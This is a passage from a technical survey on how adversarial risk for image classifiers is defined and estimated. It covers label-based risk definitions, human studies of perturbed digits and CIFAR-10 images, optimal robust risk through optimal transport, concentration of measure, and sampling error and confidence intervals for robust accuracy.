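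How much the three measures disagree depends on how the classifier is wrong. A second algorithm in the same experiments learned rules of at most eight bits. For those rules, the measures gave nearly the same values when the correct rule had between 20 and 99 bits.

### Why evaluators use the original label

Diochnos and colleagues recommend the error-region definition as the default because, unlike the other two, it counts only real misclassifications as failures. But calculating it requires the correct label of every perturbed input. A formula gives that label for conjunctions, while photographs need human judgement. An attack that takes 20 steps on each of 10,000 test images produces 200,000 images to label.

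Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) say in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* that researchers settled for a simpler definition because of this dependence on a labelling authority. These researchers restrict the adversary to small perturbations and assume that these don't change the correct label, so the test-set label can be used for the whole neighbourhood. Some perturbed images, however, have no correct label. Tramèr and colleagues put these in a "garbage class", and anyone using error-region risk would have to decide whether a confident answer to such an image is an error.

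Diochnos and colleagues separate the definition of risk from how to approximate it, and accept that the other definitions may serve as approximations when the true label of the perturbed input is unknown. Recent work such as *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) still uses the original label, and *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) describes comparison with that label as standard.

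The theoretical literature is less uniform. *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (2022) notes that there is no universally agreed definition of adversarial risk, which makes results hard to compare. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) uses two definitions of robustness. The first requires the classifier to give every neighbour its own correct label, and the second requires it to classify the centre correctly and give every neighbour that same label. The paper does not use label changes alone as the test, because a classifier that gives every input the same label would pass.

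### A hybrid definition

Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, propose to count a perturbation only if the correct label stays the same and the classifier's label does not. Their definition needs a reference classifier $g$, which for images would be human vision. A perturbation $\delta$ within the budget is adversarial if

$$f(x)=g(x),\qquad g(x+\delta)=g(x),\qquad f(x+\delta)\neq g(x).$$

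The first condition excludes inputs on which the classifier and the reference already disagree, since those are ordinary errors. The second excludes perturbations that change the label the reference assigns. Adversarial risk in this sense is the probability that a random input has a perturbation that meets the conditions, and adding it to the standard risk gives the total risk. The table compares the definitions on the four-bit examples, with the correct rule as the reference and one flip allowed.

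| Measure | Classifier and correct rule both require four bits | Classifier requires four bits, correct rule requires two |
|---|---|---|
| Standard risk | 0 | 3/16 |
| Adversarial frequency | 5/16 | 5/16 |
| Robust 0-1 risk | 5/16 | 6/16 |
| Error-region risk | 0 | 10/16 |
| Suggala and colleagues' adversarial risk | 0 | 1/16 |

In the last column, the hybrid definition counts only 1111, where switching off the third or fourth bit changes the classifier's answer but not the correct one. It does not count 1000, because the correct answer changes while the classifier's answer stays the same. The hybrid definition therefore covers classifiers that respond to irrelevant changes but misses those that ignore relevant ones.

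Suggala and colleagues designed the definition to remove a conflict between accuracy and robustness. Suppose the reference is the Bayes optimal classifier, which gives every input its most probable label and so has the lowest possible standard risk. Its adversarial risk is zero because its labels always match the reference's. It therefore minimises both risks, so minimising any weighted sum of them loses no accuracy. However, a nearly optimal classifier can still do very badly under the hybrid definition. Suggala and colleagues construct linear classifiers whose standard risk is within 0.02 of the minimum but whose adversarial risk is at least 0.95.

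They prove that the conflict still disappears when the original label replaces the reference, provided that practically no input lies within $\varepsilon$ of a point that the Bayes optimal classifier labels differently. To illustrate this, they drew points from two squares whose facing sides are 2 apart, with 70% of the points in each square having that square's more common label. They then trained linear classifiers to minimise the standard risk plus a weighted adversarial term. The standard risk stayed at 30%, the lowest possible, for L-infinity budgets up to 1, which is half the gap. Above 1, it could rise if the adversarial term had enough weight.

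A drawback of the hybrid definition is that it needs a reference classifier. An attack cannot consult human vision at every step, so Suggala and colleagues suggest that a large model trained on related data might take its place. Kim, Parviainen and Malde (2020), in *Measuring Adversarial Robustness Using a Voronoi-Epsilon Adversary*, object that the meaning of robustness then depends on which model one picks. The measure will also miss any weakness that this model shares with the classifier under test. *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* has a similar aim but takes a different approach. It criticizes the usual definition for requiring the output to stay constant around each input, and proposes that the ideal output should vary as the truth does.

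### A norm ball in place of "looks the same"

The choice of label matters only if some admissible perturbation changes the true label. In *Understanding the Error in Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Xia, Li and colleagues (2021) begin with the set of all inputs that look the same, or nearly the same, to a person, which rules out such changes. They regard the worst case over that set as the true adversarial risk. But the set is too fuzzy to write down or calculate with, so a norm ball is a convenient substitute. For example, if an attack leaves an L-infinity ball, clipping each entry of the perturbation to the budget brings it back inside.

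Xia and colleagues argue that the norm ball is generally smaller than the look-alike set it replaces, so the risk over the ball understates the true risk. Rotating a photograph by a few degrees hardly alters what a person sees, but it can change pixels near sharp edges by much more than 8/255, and networks do fail on such rotations. Xia and colleagues also sketch a decision boundary that avoids every norm ball but cuts through the look-alike set of every input, so in principle the risk can be 0 over the balls and 1 over the look-alike sets.

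A ball can also contain images that look different from the original. Tramèr and colleagues edited a photograph of a goldfinch to replace the bird with a pineapple, which took an L2 change of 19. Random noise with the same L2 norm is imperceptible in that photograph, so any L2 budget that allows the noise also allows the pineapple.

They describe the dilemma using $\varepsilon^*(x)$, the size of the smallest perturbation that gives $x$ a different true class. If the perturbation budget is below $\varepsilon^*(x)$, a classifier can satisfy the robustness requirement and still fail on larger perturbations that don't change the true class. If the budget is above $\varepsilon^*(x)$, an allowed perturbation can change the true class, and the classifier can only satisfy the requirement by mislabelling the perturbed input.

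A better distance would solve the problem if it placed every input of the same class as $x$ nearer to $x$ than any input of another class. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing such a distance is as hard as the classification task. With one labelled example of each class, anyone who had this distance could classify every input correctly by giving it the label of the nearest example.

#### Digits that change their class

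Tramèr and colleagues tested how often the true class changes within budgets that researchers had used for handwritten digits. An algorithm altered 100 test digits using similar digits from other classes, and one team member edited another 50 by hand. Forty people then labelled the results. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new digit. The algorithm succeeded on 21% of its digits at an L-infinity budget of 0.3 on the 0–1 scale, and on 37% at 0.4. Hand edits at 0.4 succeeded on 88%.

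They gave the digits altered at 0.4 to a classifier whose developers had proved that, for 87% of test digits, no perturbation of up to 0.4 could change its correct answer. On the algorithm's 100 digits, the classifier gave the original label 96% of the time but matched the people's label only 63% of the time. On the hand-edited digits, it matched their label 12% of the time. The proof is valid, but the answer it guarantees is no longer correct for many of these digits. These answers count as correct under robust risk but would count as errors under error-region risk.

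Training for robustness made this kind of failure more common. When digits were altered at a budget of 0.3 and people read them as a different digit, an ordinary network gave the new label in 33% of cases, while a network adversarially trained at that budget never did. The sample is small, but Tramèr and colleagues saw the same trend in a series of networks trained at increasing budgets.

#### Photographs at the usual budget

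Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) found in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* that the problem persists at a budget of 8/255, which is usual for CIFAR-10 and much smaller than 0.4. Their best classifier had a robust accuracy of 73.71%. They showed the 2,629 attacked images that it got wrong to three members of their team and to GPT-4, a language model that can read images. An image counted as valid if at least two of these four gave the original label, or if one person did so with high confidence.

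By this test, 727 of the images were invalid. They account for about 7 of the classifier's 26 percentage points of failures, and leaving them out raises its robust accuracy to 79.49%. Some had become too ambiguous to label. For 39% of the invalid images, the network and most of the people chose the same new class, which would be correct under the error-region definition.

The corrected figure is rough. There were only four judges, and the three people among them all belonged to the research team. The attack also supplied only one altered version of each image. Another version within the budget might keep its original class and still fool the network, which would make the image a failure after all. The judges also saw only images that the network got wrong. Some of the other 7,371 might be altered to look like a different class without changing the network's answer, and error-region risk would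 count those as failures.

*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* shows that the classes in real image datasets are separated from one another, and concludes that a classifier could in principle be both accurate and robust on them. This seems to conflict with Bartoldson and colleagues' study, but the separation is between images in a dataset, and the images in their study were created by an attack. A perturbation budget can be too small to turn any test photograph into another and still large enough to turn a blurry horse into something people would label differently.

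The problem is likely to grow as classifiers improve. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which attacks on robust networks misled people more easily than attacks on ordinary ones. Larger perturbation budgets also make the problem worse. Tramèr and colleagues point to defences that aim for robustness to perturbations of 32/255 on CIFAR-10, a size at which other researchers had already turned images of one class into another.

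### One radius for every input

Even a budget that suits most inputs will be too large for some and too small for others. Chowdhury and Urner (2021) illustrate this in *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples* with four equally likely points in the plane. The points (−1, 0.9) and (1, 0.9) have label 0, and the points (−1, 1.1) and (1, 2) have label 1. The left pair is 0.2 apart, and the right pair is 1.1 apart.

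With an L2 budget just under 0.1, the following two classifiers both have a robust risk of zero, even though their boundaries lie at different distances from the two points on the right. The first classifier's boundary is a horizontal line at height 1, which passes within 0.1 of one of those points. The second's boundary rises on the right to height 1.45, halfway between the two points, and stays 0.55 away from both.

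Raising the budget to 0.5 would reveal the difference on the right, but every classifier that labels all four points correctly would then fail on both left-hand points, giving it a robust risk of at least 50%. A classifier that gives the two left-hand points the same label and separates the right-hand pair at 1.45 has a robust risk of 25%. At this budget, an evaluator would therefore prefer a classifier that mislabels a quarter of the population to one that labels every point correctly.

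Chowdhury and Urner also work out how large a common budget $r$ can safely be. They consider the Bayes optimal classifier's adversarial frequency at $r$, which is the probability that a random input lies within $r$ of a point that this classifier labels differently. If it is 1%, the Bayes optimal classifier's robust risk at this budget is within one percentage point of the lowest possible, and any classifier with the lowest robust risk has a standard risk within one percentage point of the minimum. In one of their constructions, a budget only slightly above the safe limit makes the most accurate classifier and the most robust one disagree on half the population.

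### Sets that adapt to the data

Chowdhury and Urner's remedy is to give every input its own budget. They take the Bayes optimal classifier as a reference $g$, and extend it to places where no data occur by giving each point the label of the nearest class. A classifier should then keep its label around an input for at least as far as the reference does. In terms of pointwise robustness $\rho$, their adaptive robust risk is

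$$\Pr\big[f(x)\neq y\ \text{ or }\ \rho(f,x)<\rho(g,x)\big].$$

In the four-point example, the reference keeps its label within a distance of 0.1 around the left-hand points and 0.55 around the right-hand ones. The horizontal boundary therefore fails on (1, 0.9), while the boundary that rises to 1.45 fails on none of the points. The reference has an adaptive robust risk equal to its standard risk, so no classifier can have a lower adaptive robust risk than the most accurate one. *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness* (2021) independently proposed a similar ideal, the most robust classifier that is still as accurate as the Bayes optimal one.

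Nobody knows the Bayes optimal classifier for photographs, so Chowdhury and Urner replace it with a substitute calculated from a labelled dataset. They set the radius for each input to a fixed fraction of the distance to the nearest input with a different label. If the fraction is at most one half, balls with different labels never overlap. In the four-point example, a fraction of one half gives the same radii as the reference, 0.1 and 0.55.

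They tried the idea as a training method by adding random points from these balls to the training data of small networks. On a dataset of wavy lines in the plane, the error rate was 10.4% with ordinary training, 20.8% with points added at a fixed radius of 2, and 3.8% with the adaptive radii. The adaptive radii had the lowest error rate, or tied for it, on ten of eleven small datasets. In *Robustness Should Not Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Chowdhury and Urner (2022) present a later version of the proposal and prove that a nearest-neighbour classifier trained with such additions still converges to the lowest possible error when every input has only one possible label.

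The adaptive radius has several drawbacks. It depends on the sample, because adding data can reduce the distance to the nearest differently labelled point but never increase it. The same classifier may therefore be tested on larger balls with a small test set than with a large one. The radius also has the norm's faults, since half the distance to the nearest photograph of another class may be more than enough to paint a different object into the picture, as with the goldfinch. Finally, checking an entire ball is hard, and Chowdhury and Urner's experiments tested only ten random points in each. On images, testing so few points would miss most failures.

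Kim and colleagues give every data point the same budget, but their Voronoi-epsilon adversary may move a point only within its Voronoi cell, the region closer to that point than to any other data point. In their example, (1, 1) belongs to class A and (2, 1) to class B. With an ordinary L2 budget of 1, each point can be moved onto the other, so no classifier can be both accurate and robust. A budget of 0.5 avoids this conflict, but the measure then ignores larger changes to a point at (−2, 1), which has room for a larger budget. The Voronoi cells of (1, 1) and (2, 1) meet halfway between them, so the budget can grow without the allowed regions overlapping. The restriction has no effect when the budget is below half the smallest distance between any two data points.

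Removing the conflict in this way determines in advance which classifier scores best. Kim and colleagues prove that, with an unlimited budget, the nearest-neighbour rule scores best on the given data, and that any other classifier with a perfect score must agree with it everywhere except on the borders between cells. The measure thus becomes a test of agreement with the nearest-neighbour rule, which is weak evidence of how a classifier handles new inputs. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis does not cover generalisation.

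They also define the measure only on a fixed set of data points, which is a problem for a measure of risk. They argue that this does not matter because nobody knows the population distribution, but standard risk also concerns an unknown population, and a larger test set gives a better estimate of that risk. With the Voronoi measure, a larger test set changes the quantity being measured, because each new point shrinks the cells around it, even if they have the same label. If the population fills the input space, the cells shrink towards single points as data accumulate, and the measure tends towards ordinary accuracy.

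Fixed budgets avoid this dependence on the sample, so two laboratories that use the same norm and radius test against the same set of changes. Fixed budgets remain the usual choice. For example, *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) reports the robust accuracy of its adversarially defended CIFAR and ImageNet models at the same budgets as RobustBench.

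## The lowest robust risk any classifier can reach

A robust risk of 30% may be excellent or poor, even when evaluators agree on the budget and on which label counts as correct, because the lowest risk any classifier can reach depends on the population as well as the budget. In the one-dimensional Gaussian example, this minimum is 6.7% at a budget of 0.5 and 30.9% at a budget of 1.5. Two features of the population determine the minimum. If identical inputs sometimes have different labels, every classifier makes errors even without an adversary. If inputs of different classes lie within $2\varepsilon$ of each other, an adversary can move both to the same point, where the classifier can give only one answer.

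The optimal robust risk is the greatest lower bound on robust risk over all classifiers:

$$R^*(\varepsilon)=\inf_f R_{\text{rob}}(f,\varepsilon).$$

At a budget of zero, $R^*$ is the Bayes risk, the standard risk of the Bayes optimal classifier. $R^*$ is an infimum over every function from inputs to labels, including those nobody could compute or learn from data. A classifier whose robust risk is well above $R^*$ may therefore still be the best anyone can train.

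### Robust risk as the probability of a thickened region

The minimum is easier to study with the geometric description of robust risk that Dobriban and colleagues give, in which an input fails if it lies in the enlarged region of wrong answers. Pydi and Jog (2019), in *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings*, use the same description for a classifier that labels a region $A$ of inputs +1 and the rest, $A^c$, −1. Write $A^{\oplus\varepsilon}$ for $A$ thickened by $\varepsilon$, $p_-$ and $p_+$ for the distributions of the two classes, and $\pi_-$ and $\pi_+$ for their shares of the population. Then

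$$R_{\text{rob}}=\pi_-\,p_-\big(A^{\oplus\varepsilon}\big)+\pi_+\,p_+\big((A^c)^{\oplus\varepsilon}\big).$$

If a classifier outputs +1 for inputs of 0 or more and −1 otherwise, a budget of 0.5 thickens its +1 region to everything from −0.5 upwards and its −1 region to everything below 0.5. The thickened regions overlap between −0.5 and 0.5, where the classifier fails on inputs of both classes. A different classifier can have its overlap where few inputs occur, but only a constant classifier has no overlap.

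#### Regions without a probability

The formula assumes that both thickened regions have a probability, but they may not. Probability theory assigns probabilities only to measurable sets, because assigning one to every set would lead to contradictions. The measurable sets are usually taken to be the Borel sets, which are built from open sets by repeatedly taking complements and countable unions. Thickening $A$ takes the union of balls around all the points of $A$, and there are usually uncountably many. *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*, a later paper by Pydi and Jog, proves that for every positive budget there are Borel regions whose thickened versions are not Borel. A classifier with such a region has no robust risk under the usual definition.

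Assigning probabilities to a larger collection of sets solves this problem. Thickening a Borel set always produces an analytic set (the image of a Borel set under a continuous function). Every probability distribution extends to analytic sets in exactly one way, so robust risk is defined for every Borel region.

A more direct argument works in ordinary $d$-dimensional space. The thickened region contains every point less than $\varepsilon$ from $A$ and no point more than $\varepsilon$ from $A$. Points at a distance of exactly $\varepsilon$ may or may not belong to it, but they form a set so full of holes that its volume is zero.

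Pydi and Jog acknowledge that ignoring the problem may be harmless in applied work, but they report that it has led to incorrect proofs in theoretical papers. In *On The Existence of The Adversarial Bayes Classifier (Extended Version)*, Awasthi, Frank and Mohri (2021) correct one such error from their conference version, a statement about the measurability of thickened sets.

Points at a distance of exactly $\varepsilon$ also make it matter whether a boundary is open or closed. Suppose the classifier outputs +1 on the interval $(0,1]$ and −1 elsewhere. *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* gives the thickened version of this interval as $(-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon]$. With a budget of 0.1, the input 1.1 can move to 1, where the output is +1, but the input −0.1 can only reach 0, where the output is −1.

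Some papers avoid the measurability problem by using all points whose distance from $A$ is at most $\varepsilon$, which here gives the closed interval $[-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon]$. This set is always measurable, but it includes −0.1, which then counts as a failure even though no admissible perturbation changes its label. If a tenth of class −1 were exactly at −0.1, the two versions would differ on that tenth. When both classes have densities, single points have probability zero and both versions give the same risk.

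### The minimum as a matching problem

Pydi and Jog prove that the optimal robust risk depends only on how well the inputs of one class can be paired with those of the other. Suppose the classes are equally common and each input of class −1 is paired with an input of class +1. If the two inputs in a pair are at most $2\varepsilon$ apart, the adversary can move both to their midpoint. The classifier gives a single label there, so it fails on at least one of them. If a share $m$ of the pairs are this close, every classifier has a robust risk of at least $m/2$.

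The best matching gives the strongest bound, and the theorem states that this bound is exactly the optimum:

$$R^*(\varepsilon)=\tfrac12\big[1-D_\varepsilon(p_-,p_+)\big],$$

where $D_\varepsilon$ is the smallest share of pairs that any matching leaves more than $2\varepsilon$ apart. This is an optimal transport cost, since matching the classes amounts to moving the probability mass of one onto the other, with a charge of 1 for each unit that travels further than $2\varepsilon$ and nothing for the rest. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal obtained a similar result in the same year.

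For example, suppose class −1 consists of the points 0, 1 and 5, class +1 consists of 2, 3 and 9, all six are equally likely, and the budget is 1. Pairing 0 with 2 and 1 with 3 gives two pairs that are each 2 apart, but leaves 5 and 9, which are 4 apart. No matching leaves fewer pairs more than 2 apart, so $D_\varepsilon=1/3$ and the optimal robust risk is also 1/3. A classifier that answers −1 below 7 and +1 above achieves this risk, since it fails only on the points 2 and 3.

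#### The hardest problem the adversary can create

*The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* shows that the optimal robust risk equals the largest Bayes risk, in ordinary classification, that an adversary can create by rearranging each class distribution without moving any mass further than $\varepsilon$. The abstract refers to the "minimum Bayes error", but the minimum in the theorems is over classifiers, and the adversary chooses the pair of distributions that makes this minimum as large as possible. An adversary who must fix the rearrangement before anyone chooses a classifier therefore does as much damage as one who sees the classifier first.

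In ordinary $d$-dimensional space with any norm, this holds for any two class distributions and any class proportions, and some pair of distributions and some classifier attain the optimum. In more abstract spaces, an optimal classifier may not exist, and the proof needs every two points to have a midpoint. Bit strings measured by the number of differing bits fail this condition, because two strings that differ in one bit have nothing halfway between them. The result is for two classes, but later work extended the transport approach to several classes by matching more than two distributions at once.

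In the Gaussian example, an adversary with a budget of 0.5 can shift the class means from ±2 to ±1.5. The Bayes risk of the shifted problem is 6.68%, so no classifier can have a lower robust risk. The classifier with its threshold at 0 has exactly this robust risk, so it is optimal. The same argument works for any budget below 2.

| Budget | Lowest robust risk of any classifier | Robust risk with the threshold at 0 |
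|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| 0.5 | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| 1 | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| 1.5 | 30.9% | 30.9% |
| 2 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 2.5 | 50.0% | 69.1% |

When the budget is at least 2, the adversary can make the two classes coincide, so a constant answer is optimal. Pydi and Jog show that, for bounded populations with equally common classes, the lowest robust risk is 50% exactly when no mass has to move further than $2\varepsilon$ to turn one class distribution into the other.

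#### Why the optimal boundary can move

Because this example is symmetric, the best threshold stays at 0 until a constant classifier does better. In general, the best boundary changes with the budget, as in Pydi and Jog's formula for two Gaussian classes with the same mean. Suppose class −1 follows $N(0,1)$ and class +1 follows $N(0,4)$, so extreme values are more likely to come from class +1. The most accurate classifier predicts −1 between −1.36 and 1.36 and has a standard risk of 33.9%. At a budget of 0.5, its robust risk is 51.9%, which is worse than always giving the same answer. Moving the boundaries out to ±2.35 gives the lowest possible robust risk, 45.5%, but raises the standard risk to 38.9%.

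One can find the Bayes optimal classifier for standard risk by considering each input separately. Awasthi and colleagues note that this fails for robust risk, because the loss at an input depends on the labels the classifier assigns throughout that input's neighbourhood. They prove that a classifier with optimal robust risk exists under general conditions, and that in at least one such classifier every point belongs to some ball of radius $\varepsilon$ with a single label.

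For example, on a line, a stretch labelled +1 that is shorter than $2\varepsilon$, with −1 on both sides, never lowers the robust risk. Every input in the stretch is within $\varepsilon$ of an edge, so inputs of class +1 there fail under either label. Labelling the stretch +1 also makes nearby inputs of class −1 fail, and relabelling it −1 removes some or all of these failures.

### Small error regions that grow quickly

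Error-region risk uses the perturbed input's own true label, so a classifier that is always right achieves the minimum risk of zero at every budget. Researchers therefore ask how low this risk can be for a classifier with a given error rate on unperturbed inputs. If every set of moderate probability lies close to nearly all inputs, a property called concentration of measure, then small perturbations can cause errors on most inputs even when the classifier rarely errs on unperturbed ones.

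Diochnos and colleagues prove this for strings of $n$ random bits. For any correct rule and any classifier that mislabels 1% of the strings, an adversary who may flip about $1.17\sqrt n$ bits can raise the error-region risk to 50% when $n$ is large. For 10,000 bits, this is 117 flips, or 1.17% of the string. With about 234 flips, the risk reaches 99%. Their guarantee for strings of every length is weaker, requiring $1.52\sqrt n$ flips for 50% risk and $3.04\sqrt n$ for 99%.

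The proof starts from a classical theorem that, among sets of a given probability, balls grow least under bit flips. One such ball is the set of all strings with at most a certain number of ones. In a string of 10,000 random bits, the number of ones has a mean of 5,000 and a standard deviation of 50. The 1% of strings with the fewest ones have at most about 4,884. Turning about 117 ones into zeros is enough to move any string with up to 5,000 ones into this set, and half of all strings have that few. For any other error region of the same probability, the same number of flips is enough for at least as large a share of strings.

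Greater accuracy helps little. By the same calculation, a classifier that mislabels only one string in 10,000 reaches an error-region risk of 50% after about 186 flips. But the result assumes that all bit strings are equally likely, and Diochnos and colleagues say that it does not cover images or sound.

### Measuring concentration on photographs

Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, tested whether real images have this property. Among sets containing at least a given share of the images, they looked for the one that grows least when every point within the budget is added to it. If even this set grows a lot, every classifier that errs on at least that share of images must have a high error-region risk.

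Searching all sets is impossible, so for L-infinity budgets they considered only sets made up of everything outside a limited number of boxes. They ranked the training images by distance to their 50th nearest neighbour, grouped the most densely packed ones into clusters and drew a box around each cluster. The space outside the boxes served as the error region because it avoids the places where images are concentrated. They then measured on test images how much this region grew when expanded by the perturbation budget. They proved that the estimate converges to the true minimum as the numbers of boxes and images increase together. With more complicated families of sets, such as those defined by a neural network, the results on training images did not carry over to new images.

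The table compares their regions with trained networks whose results other researchers had published.

| Images and budget | Trained network: standard error, failures under attack | Region found: share of images before and after thickening |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, L-infinity 0.3 | 1.20%, 10.70% | 1.35%, 8.28% |
| Handwritten digits, L2 1.5 | 1.00%, 20.00% | 1.08%, 2.12% |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 12.70%, 52.96% | 14.22%, 29.21% |

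On CIFAR-10 the network failed on 53% of images, but Mahloujifar and colleagues found an error region slightly larger than the network's own that grows to only 29%. They conclude that concentration is not the only reason existing classifiers are vulnerable. Any error in their estimate probably strengthens that conclusion, because their search may have missed regions that grow less, in which case the true minimum is lower and concentration explains even less. The exception is the digits at an L-infinity budget of 0.3, where the network was within about 2.5 percentage points of the estimate.

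The comparison has two weaknesses. First, the networks' failures were counted against the original labels, while the growth of a region measures error-region risk, so the comparison assumes that perturbations within the budget don't change the true label. Bartoldson and colleagues' ambiguous images show that this is only partly true at 8/255. Second, a region may exist even if no one can train a classifier whose errors fall there.

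Later progress supports the conclusion. For an error rate near 5%, Mahloujifar and colleagues found a CIFAR-10 region that grew from 5.94% to 18.13% when expanded by 8/255. The most robust model in Bunzel's comparison has a similar standard error of 6.4% and fails on 24.72% of images under attack. The gap between the trained network and the estimate has shrunk from about 24 percentage points in 2019 to less than 7 now, so better training has removed most of it.

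### Estimating the optimum from a sample

Applying the matching formula to a finite set of labelled inputs gives an estimate of $R^*$ that tends to be too low. The optimum on a sample is the risk of the classifier that suits that sample best, and on average this is no higher than the lowest risk on the population. If all differently labelled inputs in the sample are more than $2\varepsilon$ apart, the sample optimum is exactly zero, even if the lowest population risk is higher. Pydi and Jog applied the formula to CIFAR-10 and three other image collections and obtained values above zero, so at those budgets no classifier can be fully robust even on the images in the collection.

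Kim and Kwon (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training*, prove two central limit theorems for the sample optimum. Both state that its random variation approaches a normal distribution and shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$ as the sample size $n$ grows. The first describes variation around the average sample optimum, so it does not show how far that average lies below the population's value. The second describes variation around a population value, but only after random noise has blurred both the sample and the population.

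Neither theorem applies to the usual hard budget, which allows moves up to $\varepsilon$ without penalty and forbids longer ones. Kim and Kwon replace it with a smooth penalty, such as $(\text{distance}/\varepsilon)^p$ with $p$ above 1, which lets the adversary move an input any distance but penalizes longer moves more. They give an example of what goes wrong under the hard budget. Three classes, each a third of the population, sit at the points (0, 1), (1, 0) and (−1, 0). The budget is 1, and the distance between two points is the sum of their horizontal and vertical differences. The adversary can move all three classes to (0, 0), where the classifier is right about only one, so the optimal robust risk is 2/3.

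If we move the third class slightly to the left, to (−1.001, 0), it can no longer meet either of the others, and the classifier can always recognise it. The first two classes can still meet, so the optimal risk drops from 2/3 to 1/3, however small the shift. An almost perfect estimate of the population can therefore give an optimal risk that is wrong by a factor of two.

Kim and Kwon also consider a classifier that is optimal on the sample under the smooth cost, and bound how far it can be from optimal on the population. For inputs with $d\ge 3$ dimensions, the bound shrinks like $n^{-1/d}$ in the sample size $n$, so halving it takes $2^d$ times as much data. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so no achievable sample would noticeably reduce the bound. The bound improves if the data occupy a space of much lower dimension, and because it is an upper bound, the actual error may be far smaller.

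#### How fast any method can learn

A related question is how quickly the best possible learning method approaches the minimum as data accumulate. Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, answer it for two classes by comparing robust risk with the ordinary Bayes risk $R^*(0)$. They use adversarial frequency under the name "boundary susceptibility probability" and prove that, for every classifier,

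$$\tfrac12\big[(R-R^*(0))+\mathrm{AF}\big]\ \le\ R_{\text{rob}}-R^*(0)\ \le\ (R-R^*(0))+\mathrm{AF}.$$

If no perturbation can change the label of an input, the adversary adds nothing to its standard risk. If some perturbation can, the adversary can always cause an error, while the best classifier without an adversary errs at most half the time. In the Gaussian example at a budget of 0.5, $R$ equals $R^*(0)$ and the adversarial frequency is 6.06%. The excess should therefore be between 3.03% and 6.06%, and it is 4.40%.

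For the hardest populations that meet the assumptions, the best learning method's excess risk is, up to constant factors, a statistical term plus an adversarial term. The statistical term vanishes as the sample grows. The adversarial term depends on the budget rather than the sample size, so it remains even when the population is fully known. It comes from places where the more probable label alternates over short distances. A classifier that follows every alternation has many inputs near a boundary, and one that ignores the alternations makes ordinary errors. Both terms are smaller when the label probabilities vary smoothly, but the statistical term depends on an average of the smoothness over all directions, while the adversarial term depends only on the least smooth direction.

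They also prove that a method with the fastest possible rate for standard risk cannot always have the fastest rate for robust risk. In their one-dimensional example, the budget shrinks as $n^{-1/2}$, where $n$ is the number of examples. The best excess robust risk then shrinks as $n^{-3/8}$, but only as $n^{-1/3}$ for methods that also achieve the best standard rate. The ratio between the two grows as $n^{1/24}$, which is only about 1.8 at a million examples, ignoring constant factors.

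These rates require inputs to occur throughout the unit cube, with a density that nowhere comes close to zero. Photographs do not meet this condition because they fill only a tiny part of the input space. The one experiment on real data uses three measurements from each of 569 breast cancer cases. Zhang, Peng and Yang's method had an average test error of 6.35% over budgets from 0 to 0.08, compared with 6.79% for an adversarially trained network.

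## Sampling error: what a finite test set can show

Estimating the lowest robust risk any classifier can reach may take an impossible amount of data when inputs have thousands of dimensions. Estimating one classifier's robust risk is much easier if the evaluator can tell which test inputs fail. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) explains that attacks give only an upper limit on robust accuracy, because they miss some harmful perturbations. If we assume for now that the evaluator knows for certain which test inputs fail, the only remaining error is sampling error, the gap between the share of failures in the test set and the share in the population.

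### Counting failures

Let $Z_i$ be 1 if some admissible perturbation makes test input $i$ fail, and 0 otherwise. Its value depends only on that input, its label and the classifier. As with ordinary errors, a classifier fixed in advance fails on each independently drawn input with probability $R_{\text{rob}}$, so the number of failures among $n$ inputs follows a binomial distribution. Hsu (2023), in *Some uses of the binomial distribution*, derives the mean and standard deviation of the resulting proportion for ordinary errors, and the same formulas hold here:

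$$\hat R=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n Z_i,\qquad \mathbb{E}[\hat R]=R_{\text{rob}},\qquad \text{sd}(\hat R)=\sqrt{\frac{R_{\text{rob}}(1-R_{\text{rob}})}{n}}.$$

The estimate is unbiased, and its typical error depends only on the risk and the number of inputs. *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification* (Langford, 2005) makes the same argument for ordinary classification errors, with no restriction on the type of input. Photographs with 3,072 colour values therefore need no larger a test set than single numbers do. More dimensions make it harder to tell whether an input fails, but they don't affect the sampling error. The same holds for adversarial frequency if $Z_i$ records whether the label can change.

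### Confidence intervals and sample sizes

When failures are neither very rare nor nearly universal, the estimate falls within 1.96 standard deviations of the true risk on about 95% of test sets. For a risk of 30% and 10,000 inputs, that margin is about 0.9 percentage points either way. For a risk of 50% and 1,024 inputs, it is about 3 points. The ImageNet classifiers with robust accuracies of 38.8% and 47.0% were tested on 1,000 images, so both figures also have margins of about 3 points.

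Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin that holds for every risk and every sample size:

$$\Pr\big[|\hat R-R_{\text{rob}}|\ge t\big]\le 2e^{-2nt^2}.$$

Setting the right-hand side to 5% and $t$ to 0.01 gives $n=\ln(40)/(2\times0.01^2)$, or 18,445 inputs for a margin of one percentage point. With 10,000 inputs, the margin is 1.36 points. Halving the margin takes four times as many inputs.

The exact binomial interval, also called the Clopper–Pearson interval, is usually narrower. Its upper end is the largest risk at which the observed number of failures or fewer would occur at least 2.5% of the time, and its lower end is the smallest risk at which that number or more would.

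| Failures observed | Hoeffding, 95% | Exact binomial, 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 30 of 100 | 16.4% to 43.6% | 21.2% to 40.0% |
| 512 of 1,024 | 45.8% to 54.2% | 46.9% to 53.1% |
| 3,000 of 10,000 | 28.6% to 31.4% | 29.1% to 30.9% |
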